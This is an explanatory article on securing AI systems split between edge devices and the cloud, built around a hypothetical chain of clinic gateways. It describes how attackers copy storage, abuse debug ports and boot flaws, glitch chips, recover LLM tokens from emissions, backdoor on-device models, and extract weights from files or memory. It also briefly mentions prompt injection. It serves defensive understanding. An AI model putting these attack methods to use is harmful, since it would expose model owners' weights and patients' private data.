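# Security of AI systems split between edge devices and the cloud

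## What is a split deployment, and who has to trust whom?

A split deployment is an AI system that runs partly on an edge device and partly in a cloud data centre. An edge device is hardware that runs AI near the user or the sensor, outside the provider's data centre, such as a phone, a car, a camera, a factory gateway or a server in a customer's building. The split matters for security because different organisations usually control the two parts, and whoever controls a machine can read and change what runs on it unless something prevents that.

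Engineers have reasons to use both the device and the cloud. Running a model locally keeps sensitive data on the device, avoids the delay of a round trip to a server and works without a connection, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones. Vendors keep large language models off users' devices for two reasons, according to *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026). These models have billions of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and phones and embedded devices mostly lack the memory and computing power to run them. Even if devices could run them, many owners would not ship them, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

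### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement uses two models. A small one on the device answers what it can, and software passes harder requests to a larger one in the cloud. In June 2026 Apple described a family of models built this way, with a 3-billion-parameter model on the device (a parameter is one weight), a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable hardware, and larger models on its servers. According to Apple's guide for Mac users, the system checks whether the device can handle each request and can use the servers for more complex ones. Microsoft is adding Windows 11 features that run on the PC or in the cloud as needed, according to *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026).

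A split system can route work by confidentiality rather than difficulty. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks) sold by Perplexity, an AI search company. The agent can start a job in the cloud and hand the confidential parts to a smaller model on the user's Mac. The two rules conflict when a request is both hard and confidential, because routing by difficulty sends that request to the cloud.

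In split inference there is only one model, and the cut runs through it: the device runs the first layers and the cloud runs the rest. What crosses the network is activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between its layers. Fan and Wang write the model as a chain of $Q$ blocks, of which the device holds the first $Q_1$ and the server the remaining $Q - Q_1$, with $Q_1$ much smaller than $Q$. If $h_0$ stands for the user's text turned into numbers and $F_C$ for the device's blocks, the device sends

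$$h_{Q_1} = F_C(h_0)$$

and the server finishes the calculation.

Untukmu.AI, an Indonesian gift-recommendation service, built a split deployment on Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights are public. According to Meta's *How an online gifting site is using Llama* (2024), the customer's device runs the first of 32 layers and the company's servers run the other 31. The device merges the prompt with the customer's stored profile, computes one layer and sends the resulting activations to the server. The server predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and returns it, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete. Untukmu.AI says this keeps personal data from reaching it, but Fan and Wang reconstructed inputs from activations, which puts that claim in serious doubt. Even without an attack, the server assembles the final text and sends it to the user and the third-party vendor, so the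 company has the answer, though not necessarily the profile. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) avoids this exposure by running both the first and last steps of the model on the local machine, so that only activations pass between it and the server.

A provider can also put its whole model on hardware that the customer owns, as Google does with Gemini. In the version described in Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys, installs and maintains a server in a configuration that Google has certified, while Google supplies and manages the software. The server has eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, and a Google technician has to visit to set it up. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's network. Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no outside connection, and supplies the hardware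 for it, according to Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

The last arrangement divides the work by time, with the cloud training the model and the device then running it. The cloud sends updates to the device, and the device sends back selected data. Tesla's cars work this way. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the car processes its camera data on board by default, and the company needs the owner's consent before it takes recordings for "fleet learning", meaning training on data from customers' cars. The improved model comes back as an over-the-air update. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10* credit better handling of complex intersections to training on hard examples from the fleet. For companies that don't want to build such a system themselves, AWS's *Perform machine learning inference* describes a product that deploys cloud-trained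 models to a customer's edge devices and runs them there on local data.

Real products mix these. A Tesla drives on its local networks, but when the driver talks to the Grok assistant, xAI processes the conversation.

### A chain of 200 clinics

A hypothetical company runs 200 clinics. Each has a gateway, a small server in a back room, running a 3-billion-parameter language model. The company made this model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further) on its private data, including consultation notes. Staff use it for everyday questions and paperwork. When a case is too hard for the small model, the gateway sends it to a larger model that a cloud company owns and runs.

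The local model has 3 billion weights, the same as Apple's smaller on-device model, so its size is not unusual. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 12 billion bits, or about 1.5 gigabytes. A thief could copy it onto a cheap memory stick or send it out of the building over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in two minutes. Any one of the 200 identical copies would be enough.

### Parties and what they stand to lose

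Five parties matter in nearly all of these systems: the model owner, the device owner, the user, the cloud operator and the chip maker. One organisation can fill several of these roles. The clinic company owns the gateways and the fine-tuned model. Its staff are the users, though much of the data they type in concerns patients. The cloud company owns the larger model and operates the machines it runs on. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems built from several components, adds two more: the owners of the training data and the developers of third-party software. Both matter to the clinics. For example, the patients whose notes were used in the fine-tuning have a stake in the model, though they may never have heard of it.

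Anyone who relies on hardware protections, on the device or in the cloud, also has to trust the chip maker's design and factories. Banerjee and colleagues count hidden circuits inserted during manufacture as a threat to every other party's secrets.

Four assets are at stake:

- **Weights.** They represent the cost of training, and they can also give away the training data. Banerjee and colleagues describe membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was among the examples a model learned from.
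- **User data.** For the clinics this means the questions, the notes and the answers.
- **Credentials.** These are the keys and passwords with which a gateway identifies itself to the cloud and to the clinic's other systems. The company can cancel a stolen credential, which it cannot do with stolen weights, but until it does so the thief can pass for the clinic.
- **Correct behaviour.** Huang and colleagues give the case of an attacker who takes a traffic-sign model out of an app, implants a backdoor (a hidden response to a chosen trigger) and puts the app back together. Nobody has lost any data, yet a marked sign now produces the wrong reading.

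### Encryption, isolation and proof

Encryption at rest protects stored files, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Neither protects data while it is being used, because ordinary processors compute on readable numbers, so the software has to decrypt the weights or the patient's notes into memory before the model can run. In a split-inference system that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, standard encryption protects the link. They acknowledge that this stops eavesdroppers but that the cloud still decrypts the activations it has to work on.

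Encryption in use is meant to cover that gap. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a program runs and decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data from the machine's own operating system. Confidential computing means running whole workloads inside TEEs, with memory encrypted during use. Google Cloud says one such product aims to remove the machine's operator from the trust boundary, so that you do not have to trust the people who run the computer with its contents.

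Isolation is of little use to remote users unless they can verify that it is switched on. Attestation lets them check what software a machine is running. The machine takes a fingerprint of its software, the hardware signs it, and the remote party compares it with a list of approved versions. Key release means handing over a decryption key only after attestation has passed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* and a Google paper on Private AI Compute describe the private clouds each company has built around such checks. For the customer-owned Gemini servers, Google Cloud requires a constant connection for continuous attestation. If the attestation signal fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines holding the model shut down until it returns.

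A side channel leaks information through timing, power use, radio emission or traffic size rather than through the output. Huang and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers recorded a device's power use while it ran known models, trained a predictor on the recordings, and used it to infer the architecture of an unknown model. The researchers planted no malicious code on the target.

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. Fan and Wang assume a server operator of this kind, who returns correct answers and only tries to reconstruct the user's text from the activations. A defence should at least withstand this relatively weak attacker, but one that does may still fail against an operator who tampers with the replies.

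### Where an attacker can stand

| Position | What the attacker can reach | Example in the clinic chain |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the device | Storage, memory chips, debug ports and power supply, with time to work on them | A burglar, a repair contractor, or an employee who takes a gateway home |
| Malware on the device | Whatever the operating system can reach, including a model already decrypted in memory | A poisoned software update that installs itself on many gateways |
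| Network observer | The packets, to record, replay, alter or block; with good encryption, their size and timing but not their contents | Someone on the clinic's wireless network or at its internet provider |
| Cloud insider | Host machines, storage and logs; also requests and weights in memory, unless encryption in use covers them | An administrator at the cloud company who reads the hard cases |
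| Other cloud tenant | Shared hardware, watched through its effects on speed and caches | An unrelated customer whose program runs on the same server |

Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers on a scale that fits this table fairly well. The weakest attacker has only remote access to the service. The second has privileged software access, as malware with administrator rights or a cloud administrator would. The third has "digital hardware access", which is typical of a fellow tenant who can read a shared machine's performance counters. The strongest has physical access, which the survey describes as common at the edge, where untrusted owners often control the devices. A split deployment therefore places a copy of a valuable asset where the most powerful attackers are most likely to be.

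Attacker positions differ in how easy they are to reach, as well as in the power they give. Huang and colleagues note that on phones, attacks on the model file are often practical because the developer ships the file to everyone, and an attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. Spying on a running model is also practical on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on a stranger's. For the clinics, theft of the fine-tuned weights from one gateway is therefore a more plausible worry than live surveillance of a particular consultation, though the surveillance might do more harm to the patient.

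The table leaves out attackers who only send text. They can steer a model by hiding instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection), without compromising either machine.

### The device owner as victim and as suspect

A model can be split at the same point whether the designer distrusts the cloud or the device. Cunningham's system treats the local machine as trusted and the cloud machine as untrusted. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the user, or a local application the user trusts, controls the device, and that the cloud operator is curious about the user's data. Both designs are meant to protect the device owner by limiting what information leaves the device.

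*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) also divides a model's work between two places, but it starts from the model owner's concern that whoever holds an edge device could steal the weights stored on it. Fan and Wang list benefits of split inference for both parties: the user does not send raw text, and the owner does not hand over most of the weights. That accurately describes what crosses the network, but a designer still has to choose whom to defend against. For example, moving more layers onto the device gives its holder more of the model to steal.

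On customer-owned hardware, both suspicions apply at once. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for confidential computing on its GPUs, sets out what each party may and may not have. The enterprise that supplies the data cannot see the unencrypted weights. The model provider cannot access the enterprise's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs. The platform operator, who runs the physical machine, has neither the model keys nor access to decrypted memory. The operator can still switch the machine off, and the other parties trust it only to launch the service correctly and keep it available.

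NVIDIA also lists threats this scheme does not stop, including side channels, physical attack, a malicious software image from the model provider, and an application that logs its own users' data. Leaving out physical attack is tolerable in a guarded data centre, but in a customer's building a potential attacker may have access to the server room.

The clinic company can be either the party at risk or the party that isn't trusted. When its gateway sends a hard case to the cloud, the company and its patients are at risk from the cloud administrator. If the cloud company then installs a copy of its larger model at the clinics' headquarters to reduce traffic, the clinic company becomes the untrusted party because it holds the cloud company's weights, even though nothing about the clinics has changed.

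### Who decides what to trust

In cloud AI, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the weights, and the customer mostly accepts the result. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, describes how moving to the edge transfers trust decisions from cloud providers to the customer, who operates more of the system. The model provider still faces risk because its model now runs on a machine it does not control. Microsoft also stresses that a malicious firmware update or a prompt injection can strike the same environment that holds the model, the data, the credentials and the access to physical equipment.

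Microsoft's remedy is to ask for evidence before releasing anything sensitive. Attestation is used to check whether the machine and its running software are acceptable. Provenance, a verifiable record of who built a component and how, is used to check the weights, tool descriptions and document indexes. Microsoft wants both because an approved machine can load a poisoned model, and a compromised machine can run a genuine one. Since machines change after they pass a check, permissions and keys should be released as leases, which expire unless renewed. Neither kind of evidence prevents a model from following bad instructions, so Microsoft also puts a fixed rule-based component between the model and the outside world to decide whether to allow each action the model recommends.

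Microsoft, which sells cloud and security products, offers this as design advice and gives no measurements of how well the pattern works. The claim that decisions move to the customer is also somewhat too broad. On the customer-owned Gemini servers, Google certifies the hardware, maintains the attestation link and cuts off the model when the link fails, so Google still makes the decision about Gemini's weights. The customer decides about its own data and credentials, and about any model it chose or trained itself. Microsoft allows for this when it says that evidence serves customers containing a model's behaviour, publishers protecting their weights, and integrators checking the supply chain.

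Microsoft advises organisations to list their sensitive assets and name the party responsible for releasing each one. The first asset on the clinic company's list is the fine-tuned weights, and the company itself must decide which gateways may decrypt them. It must also decide which patient notes may go to the cloud, and what proof it requires about the machines that will receive them. The cloud company must decide whether to answer a machine that presents a gateway's credential from a building its staff have never visited.

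## What can an attacker do with the device in hand?

Unlike a network attacker, someone who carries a gateway out of that building can remove its storage, connect to ports inside the case, change what the processor loads at startup, and take measurements while it runs. These attacks need very different amounts of time, skill and equipment. The order in the table is rough, because one new software flaw can reduce the work from months to an afternoon.

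| Attack | What it takes | What the attacker gains | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the storage | A screwdriver and a cheap adapter | Every unencrypted file, often including deleted ones | Disk encryption with a key bound to the chip |
| Use a debug port | A cable, and sometimes a software flaw | Often full control of the running system | Ports locked in software or disabled by fuses |
| Replace or subvert the boot software | A flaw that is hard to find but easy to reuse | Control from start-up, sometimes with the disk key | Secure boot and measured boot |
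| Disturb the chip's voltage | Soldering skill and a few hundred euros of tools | A way past a check that has no software flaw | Voltage monitors, tamper response, keys that software cannot read |
| Measure emissions | A laboratory oscilloscope, a probe and thousands of recordings | Keys, weights or text that the device is processing | Shielding and randomised computation |

### Taking out the storage

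Copying the device's storage takes the least skill. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker working with the victims' lawyers examined a copy of the storage from a crashed Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs the car's driving AI. In a Starbucks in 2024, he took only minutes to find crash data that the car had marked for deletion in 2019. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so a clinic gateway that deletes old notes every night may still hold many of them.

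Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, provided that the key isn't stored there too. Designers therefore derive the key from a secret inside the processor. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers that run AI in robots, cameras and industrial machines, can work this way. Kaiser describes the procedure in *Security Advisory* (September 2026). On its first start, the board encrypts its main partition with a passphrase that a protected program derives from a key in the chip. Even the person who installed the software doesn't know that key. On every later start, the start-up script gets the passphrase from the same program.

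Each board should have its own passphrase, as in the design that NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* describes. If all 200 gateways in a chain shared one, an attacker who got it from one gateway could unlock the disks of the other 199. *CVE-2026-24148* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an insecure default on Jetson boards that could expose encrypted data across devices sharing a machine ID. Copying one disk image to many machines is a common cause of duplicate IDs, and a chain with 200 identical gateways might well set them up that way.

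Encryption protects a disk that has been removed from its device. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* warns that it does not protect against someone who takes over a flawed program on the running machine or has stolen a login. Bootlin, an embedded-Linux consultancy, says in its 2025 slides that encryption stops read-only attacks on offline hardware and "essentially" nothing else. Most gateways have to restart after a power cut with nobody there to type a password, so they unlock their own disks. A thief who takes the whole box can plug it in and wait for the disk to unlock, and then needs only a way to take control of the running system.

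### Using a debug port

Engineers build debug ports and service modes into devices so that they can load software and find faults. If these still work in the finished product, a thief can use them too. Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes an example in cameras made by Flock Safety, a US company. Pressing a button on the back of the camera in a certain sequence made it open a Wi-Fi hotspot, through which anyone nearby could turn on debugging and install software. Jon Gaines, who discovered the flaw, said the slowest step was waiting for the hotspot to start. The cameras also had exposed USB ports, so a device imitating a keyboard could have entered commands.

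*CVE-2025-47822*, a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists an on-chip debug interface with improper access control in Flock Safety's licence-plate readers, with a severity score of 6.4 out of 10. Flock responded to the research with a customer advisory and registered the vulnerabilities in the public database.

Manufacturers can lock a port in software, but a flaw in the surrounding software can let an attacker bypass the lock. Tesla had locked debugging on the unit that handles its cars' mobile connection. Plaskett and Hudson (2025), in *Technical Advisory*, bypassed the lock by exploiting a flaw that let them write files they should not have been able to, and gained root access (full administrator control). Software versions before 2025.14 were vulnerable.

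A fuse is harder to get around. It is a one-time switch inside the chip, and NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* lists fuses that restrict debug access on Jetson boards. Once someone burns a fuse by setting its bit to 1, nobody can set it back to 0. This makes repairs harder, because the owner's own engineers lose the debug port too. These fuses also don't protect a USB socket or a service menu that ordinary software controls. A clinic company that buys boards with this feature isn't protected until it or its supplier burns the fuses on each board.

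### Getting in at start-up

An attacker who can't get into the running system can try to replace the software that starts it. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. On a Jetson board, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory inside the chip, called the boot ROM, so an attacker can't replace it. This code checks the signature on the boot software, using a public key whose fingerprint the owner has burned into fuses. If the signature is valid, the boot software starts and checks the next piece, and so on. NVIDIA's fuse-based chain ends at the bootloader, which uses a separate set of keys to check what it loads. If a designer sets up only the fuses, the bootloader is verified but may still start an operating system supplied by an attacker.

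Measured boot records a fingerprint of each stage as it loads, but doesn't necessarily block any stage from running. The chip can then withhold the disk key if the fingerprints are wrong, or a remote server can check them during attestation. Both methods establish which software is running, but not that it is free of flaws.

In May 2026, Kaiser, a researcher at the security company ONEKEY, found a flaw in NVIDIA's start-up script. The script read settings from a file on an unencrypted partition and ran part of the file's contents as a command. An attacker with physical access to the board could therefore add commands to the file, and the script would run them. Secure boot did not prevent this because the script itself was correctly signed. Measured boot might also have missed the change, unless it measured the settings as well as the code.

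NVIDIA tells designers to have the protected program stop handing out the disk passphrase once the disk is open, and calls this step crucial. Kaiser's commands ran before that happened, which made the flaw worse. They also had full administrator rights, so he could request the passphrase. Two entries from March 2026 had already described flaws in this part of the system, and Kaiser says they inspired his find. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) describes a way to inject start-up arguments with physical access, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) describes a passphrase program that stayed enabled when it should not have.

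NVIDIA has fixed the script in three of its four affected software branches. The fourth, which serves two of the newer modules, had no fix when Kaiser published. He advises owners to put a password on the boot menu and to burn their own key into the chip in place of the default, since an attacker who knows the default key can replace protected boot settings. Updating may not be enough unless the board also rejects older releases, because their signatures remain valid after someone finds a flaw in the software.

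Recovery modes, which exist to rescue a device that won't start, are another way around the chain. In February 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of a flaw in the recovery mode of Jetson AGX Orin boards that let someone with physical access load untrusted code. NVIDIA issued an update for that flaw. The Tegra X2, an older chip, has a flaw in its boot ROM that NVIDIA cannot fix with an update, so the only complete remedy is a different chip. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a Chaos Computer Club talk from December 2025, reports that the flaw affects every Tegra X2 and that the speaker's exploit also works on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers.

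### Making the chip skip a check

Fault injection makes hardware execute correct software wrongly, so the attacker doesn't need a software bug. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly lowers the processor's supply voltage during a security check. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* quotes Christian Werling of TU Berlin describing the effect on a Tesla processor: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

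Researchers at TU Berlin later did this to Autopilot. In *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a Chaos Computer Club talk in December 2023, they reported that they had gained root access and could extract code and user data. They also obtained the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Notebookcheck put the cost of their tools at 600 euros.

One fault was enough because every later signature in the boot chain depends on Tesla's root certificate, which the chip checks against a stored fingerprint. The researchers substituted their own certificate. Normally the chip would have detected the mismatch and stopped, but a glitch during the comparison made it accept the false certificate and, with it, every later signature that was valid under that certificate.

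Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that mostly the same attack worked on Tesla's next generation, Hardware 4. They met "no new mitigations", although they had to remove more components from the board. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. They could make 33 attempts a second, so they succeeded about every six seconds on average.

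Kühnapfel and colleagues list the computer's identity key and the key that encrypts the driving model's weights as extractable, and the storage key as possibly extractable. The chip's root key and another built-in key seemed to be safe. They advise designers to keep keys in hardware slots wherever possible, so that software can use a key without reading it. Tesla has moved from unencrypted to encrypted storage over successive generations of the computer, and the hacker in the Florida case says he couldn't get the data out if a similar crash happened today. Copying the storage is therefore much harder than it was in older cars, but voltage glitching has not become much harder, at least up to Hardware 4.

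A glitch has no lasting effect on the chip. VicOne's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* notes that the attacker must repeat it at every restart. This makes it harder to modify a car permanently, but it hardly matters to a thief who needs only one successful start to copy a key.

Glitching a chip also takes less skill now. Finding the right moment and depth for a glitch used to take a lot of trial and error, but *GlitchLab* (2026) presents a system that automates the search. It tries a setting, classifies the chip's response and uses that to choose the next setting. On three units of the same model, both of its search methods found a working fault in every campaign, while the reference configurations never got past the password check. The attacks targeted test programs, so the result doesn't show that a commercial device could be broken as quickly.

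Better processor design can make physical attacks harder, but it does not prevent them. In one such design, CHERI, the hardware attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, to stop software from reading or writing where it should not. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) tested the design by emulation and found that a fault could corrupt the stored limits or skip the check that enforces them. CHERI still makes remote attacks much harder.

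The more direct defences are designed to detect the disturbance. A voltage or clock monitor resets the chip when the signal it checks is abnormal. Tamper response erases keys when a sensor detects an opened case or abnormal conditions. *Happy Little Accidents*, a 2025 TROOPERS talk about a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser (not an AI device), credits voltage and clock monitors, sealed fuses and memory protection with limiting a glitching attack to partial success. However, sensors can miss a disturbance that is small or fast enough. They also need power to keep working after a thief unplugs the device, and a false alarm can erase a gateway's keys if someone accidentally knocks it off a shelf.

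### Measuring what the chip gives off

A processor's electrical activity produces weak radio emissions that depend on the numbers it is processing. Researchers have long used these emissions to recover encryption keys, and more recently the weights of neural networks. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues used them to recover text.

One attack targeted a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter language model. An oscilloscope recorded the signal from a small magnetic loop probe placed against the underside of the board, at the processor. The attacker doesn't need to log in or alter any software.

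They concentrated on the last calculation the model makes before each token. By then the model has condensed everything it has read and written so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state $h$. It multiplies this by a fixed table $W$ with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens it knows:

$$z = Wh$$

The result $z$ contains a score for every token, and the program uses these scores to pick the next token. The multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds, which is a long time for an attacker to record, and the emissions during it varied with $h$.

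The researchers collected 120,750 recordings while the model produced one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They turned each recording into a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time, and trained an image classifier on most of them. On recordings held back for testing, the classifier identified the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Classifiers that used the raw signal were right only 5% to 7% of the time. With only 250 training recordings per word, the image classifier's accuracy was still 89%.

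A classifier trained on 50 words can't identify any others. To recover other words, the researchers trained a network to estimate $h$ from the trace and multiplied the estimate by $W$, which is public because Meta has released the model. For words in the training set, this method picked the right token out of all 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. For 25 words outside the training set, the best version placed the right token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never in the top five. An attacker would therefore get a shortlist of candidates for a new word and often a sense of the topic. In an earlier version, for example, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

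Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from the estimated hidden state, and 88.7% of the reconstructions contained the right keyword. This result is less alarming than it sounds because every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and the keyword, so the reply already contained most of what there was to recover. A clinician's question about a patient would be much longer and would not contain the answer.

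The laboratory conditions helped in several ways:

- The researchers fixed the processor at 1,500 MHz, while a device in normal use changes speed all the time.
- Every reply had exactly two tokens with the keyword second, so they always knew which calculation to look at.
- The device itself sent a trigger signal that they used to line up the traces. They expect that pattern matching could replace it, but they did not demonstrate this.
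- An attacker must first record thousands of labelled traces on a reference device. Here the training and test traces came from the same collection, so the accuracy figures don't tell us how well the method carries over to another board, or to the same board a week later.

The model also ran on an ordinary processor, whereas many edge devices use GPUs, whose higher speeds and parallel processing may make the signal harder to read. The researchers suggest shielding the device, shuffling the order of the multiplications, or mixing random values into the calculation, but they leave measuring the overhead of these defenses to later work. Even so, their result weakens the common argument that text is private because it never leaves the device.

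### Changing the model instead of taking it

An attacker who has the device can also alter it and give it back. In Huang and colleagues' survey of AI on phones, integrity (resistance to unauthorised changes) is a separate goal from secrecy, and a defence that protects one may not protect the other. For example, an attacker can replace a model without reading the original.

The survey covers several ways to change how a model on the device behaves. In one, the attacker adds a branch to the model that changes the answer when a trigger appears in the input. TYPHON, a more recent attack, rewrites selected weights without any training, and the altered model still does well on normal inputs. An attacker can also leave the model alone and change the code that prepares its input, for instance by rotating images. A quick test on a few ordinary inputs would probably miss a backdoor of this kind. However,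 the few weights that control a particular behaviour are hard to find, which Huang and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to TYPHON-style attacks. An attacker can avoid this problem by replacing the whole file with another working model.

Research on defences has concentrated on theft. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers and found that about a quarter of the attack papers, but half of the defence papers, dealt with stealing intellectual property. Some kinds of attack had no defence papers, including inputs crafted to fool a model, even though about a third of the attack papers dealt with such inputs.

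The basic defence against a changed model file is for the company to sign the original. Software that secure boot has already checked then verifies the signature before loading the model. This extends the boot chain to the model, which standard secure boot doesn't do by itself. An attacker who has broken the chain at an earlier point can remove the check.

The local data store is harder to protect because it changes every day. Suppose the clinic gateway looks up drug doses in a folder of documents and passes what it finds to the model. An attacker who changes a maximum dose in that folder can make a correctly signed model give wrong advice. The company can sign the reference documents, since it publishes them centrally, but it can't sign notes that staff add during the day. To detect tampering with those notes, the gateway can keep a fingerprint of them, updated with each addition and protected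 by a key in the chip, or compare its copy with one at headquarters. Software that has taken over the running gateway could still make changes that look like a doctor's.

### One stolen gateway

How much a burglar can get from a gateway stolen from a clinic's back room depends on how the company set it up. If the disk is unencrypted, a burglar with no special skill can get the fine-tuned weights, any stored notes and the gateway's credentials within an hour. If the disk is encrypted with a key bound to the gateway's chip, the disk is useless on its own. The burglar then has to start the whole gateway and look for a way in, such as an open debug port or, if the gateway runs the affected software, a boot flaw like Kaiser's.

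If neither works, the burglar can sell the gateway to someone who knows how to glitch a chip. The company can't count on glitching being too expensive, since 600 euros of tools were enough for the Autopilot computer. But the skill is still uncommon, and few burglars would know that the gateway contains anything worth the trouble, though a competitor who wants the model might.

A thief who keeps the gateway gains little by measuring its emissions, because no doctor is typing into it, and nothing by altering its model. A repair contractor is better placed for both attacks because the gateway goes back into service. The contractor could leave a probe inside to measure emissions, or alter the model and affect every patient the clinic sees afterwards. A gateway that comes back from repair therefore needs its software, model and documents checked again before it handles patient data, and someone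 should look inside the case for a probe.

A stolen gateway stops receiving updates, so a thief who can't get into it can wait for someone to find a flaw. Someone who stole a Jetson-based gateway in April 2026 only had to wait until September, when Kaiser published a method. NVIDIA's fixes protect only the boards that clinics still have. The company can cancel the gateway's credentials on the day of the theft, but it should assume that somebody will eventually read whatever was on the disk.

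The company could limit what a thief gets by keeping less data on the gateway, for example by moving consultation notes to headquarters each night and securely erasing the local copies. It could also keep part of the disk key on its own server and release it only to gateways it still possesses. A stolen gateway would then stay locked when it restarted, even if the thief found a new flaw in its boot software. But if a clinic's power and internet failed together, it couldn't restart its gateway until the connection came back.

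## Can the model be copied off the device?

Someone trying to steal the clinics' model may want either its exact weights (the 3 billion numbers that the company's training produced) or a surrogate model, an imitation that performs about as well as the original. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for both kinds of theft, but they require different kinds of access and do different damage.

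A rival that wants to sell the same product would probably settle for a surrogate, but someone looking for traces of patients' notes would do better with the exact weights. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that follow-up attacks, such as membership inference, are easier and more accurate with a plain copy of the model than with the ability to query it alone.

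A surrogate can also be accurate without closely matching its target. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, use "fidelity" for how closely an imitation matches its target. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly could disagree on 20% of them if they made their mistakes on different questions.

An attacker can read the model file, read the memory of a device that is running the model, record the chip's emissions, or train an imitation, called a surrogate, on the model's answers. Reading the file or the memory gives the attacker all the exact weights. Researchers have so far used emissions to recover either the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) or a small number of weights.

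### Reading the model file

On a phone, the attacker unpacks a copy of the app and looks for the file extensions that common AI frameworks use. A model file normally contains both the architecture and the weights, so an unprotected file is a complete, working model.

A 2019 study described by Nayan and colleagues scanned 16,500 apps from Google Play and found 211 models, of which 39.2% were obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) and 19.2% were encrypted. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a larger study, covered 46,753 Android apps from the US and Chinese markets and found that 41% of the apps that ran AI on the device had no protection for their models. According to Nayan and colleagues, the unprotected share ranged from 34% to 76% across the three app stores it covered.

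Protected models often weren't much safer. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) reported that they could extract the models from two thirds of the apps with encrypted models that they studied, using "unsophisticated analysis". This affected more than 300 apps, partly because many apps used the same encrypted model, so breaking one exposed the rest. The researchers contacted 12 major vendors and five replied. Two had been unaware of the leak or its impact, and two knew about the problem but had no good solution.

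These counts are old and predate language models on phones. More recent, indirect evidence comes from THEMIS, a tool that adds an ownership mark to a model inside a finished app. It succeeded on 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play, according to a 2026 survey of AI on phones by Huang and colleagues. The tool has to reach a model and rewrite it, so this suggests that outsiders can still access most of these models. It failed on apps that resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption code.

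There is much less evidence for language models. Huang and colleagues say that research on AI in phones has concentrated on image classification and left language processing unexplored. That is a little too strong, since their own survey includes an attack that recovers language-model weights and two systems for protecting them. But the survey has no figures for how many apps ship a language model, or how many of those apps protect it.

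An attacker who has copied the model file can't always use it. Nayan and colleagues note that the attacker still has to work out what input the model expects and what its outputs mean, sometimes by studying the app's code. This is easier with a language model, which takes and returns text, provided the attacker also copies the tokeniser, the small file that converts between text and numbers.

Disk encryption protects the model file on the clinic gateway only until the gateway starts. After that, malware with administrator rights can copy the model as easily as if the disk were unencrypted.

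### Reading memory after decryption

A developer can encrypt the model file separately, so that a program that copies it can't read it. Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both offer this. But the device has to run the model without the developer present, so it must hold the key or be able to fetch it. Sun and colleagues found apps that shipped the key in the same package as the model, so an attacker could take the package apart and get both.

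Even if an app fetches the key from a server and deletes it right after use, the decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded. An attacker who controls the device can wait for the app to decrypt the model and then copy it from memory. ModelXtractor, a tool from the *Mind Your Weight(s)* study, monitors an app as it runs and finds the area of memory where the AI framework reads the decrypted model. According to Nayan and colleagues, it recovered models that had three layers of encryption, because the app had removed all three before running the model.

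Homomorphic encryption could in principle close this gap, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Nayan and colleagues consider its overhead far too high for real applications. Decrypting the model only inside a TEE is more practical.

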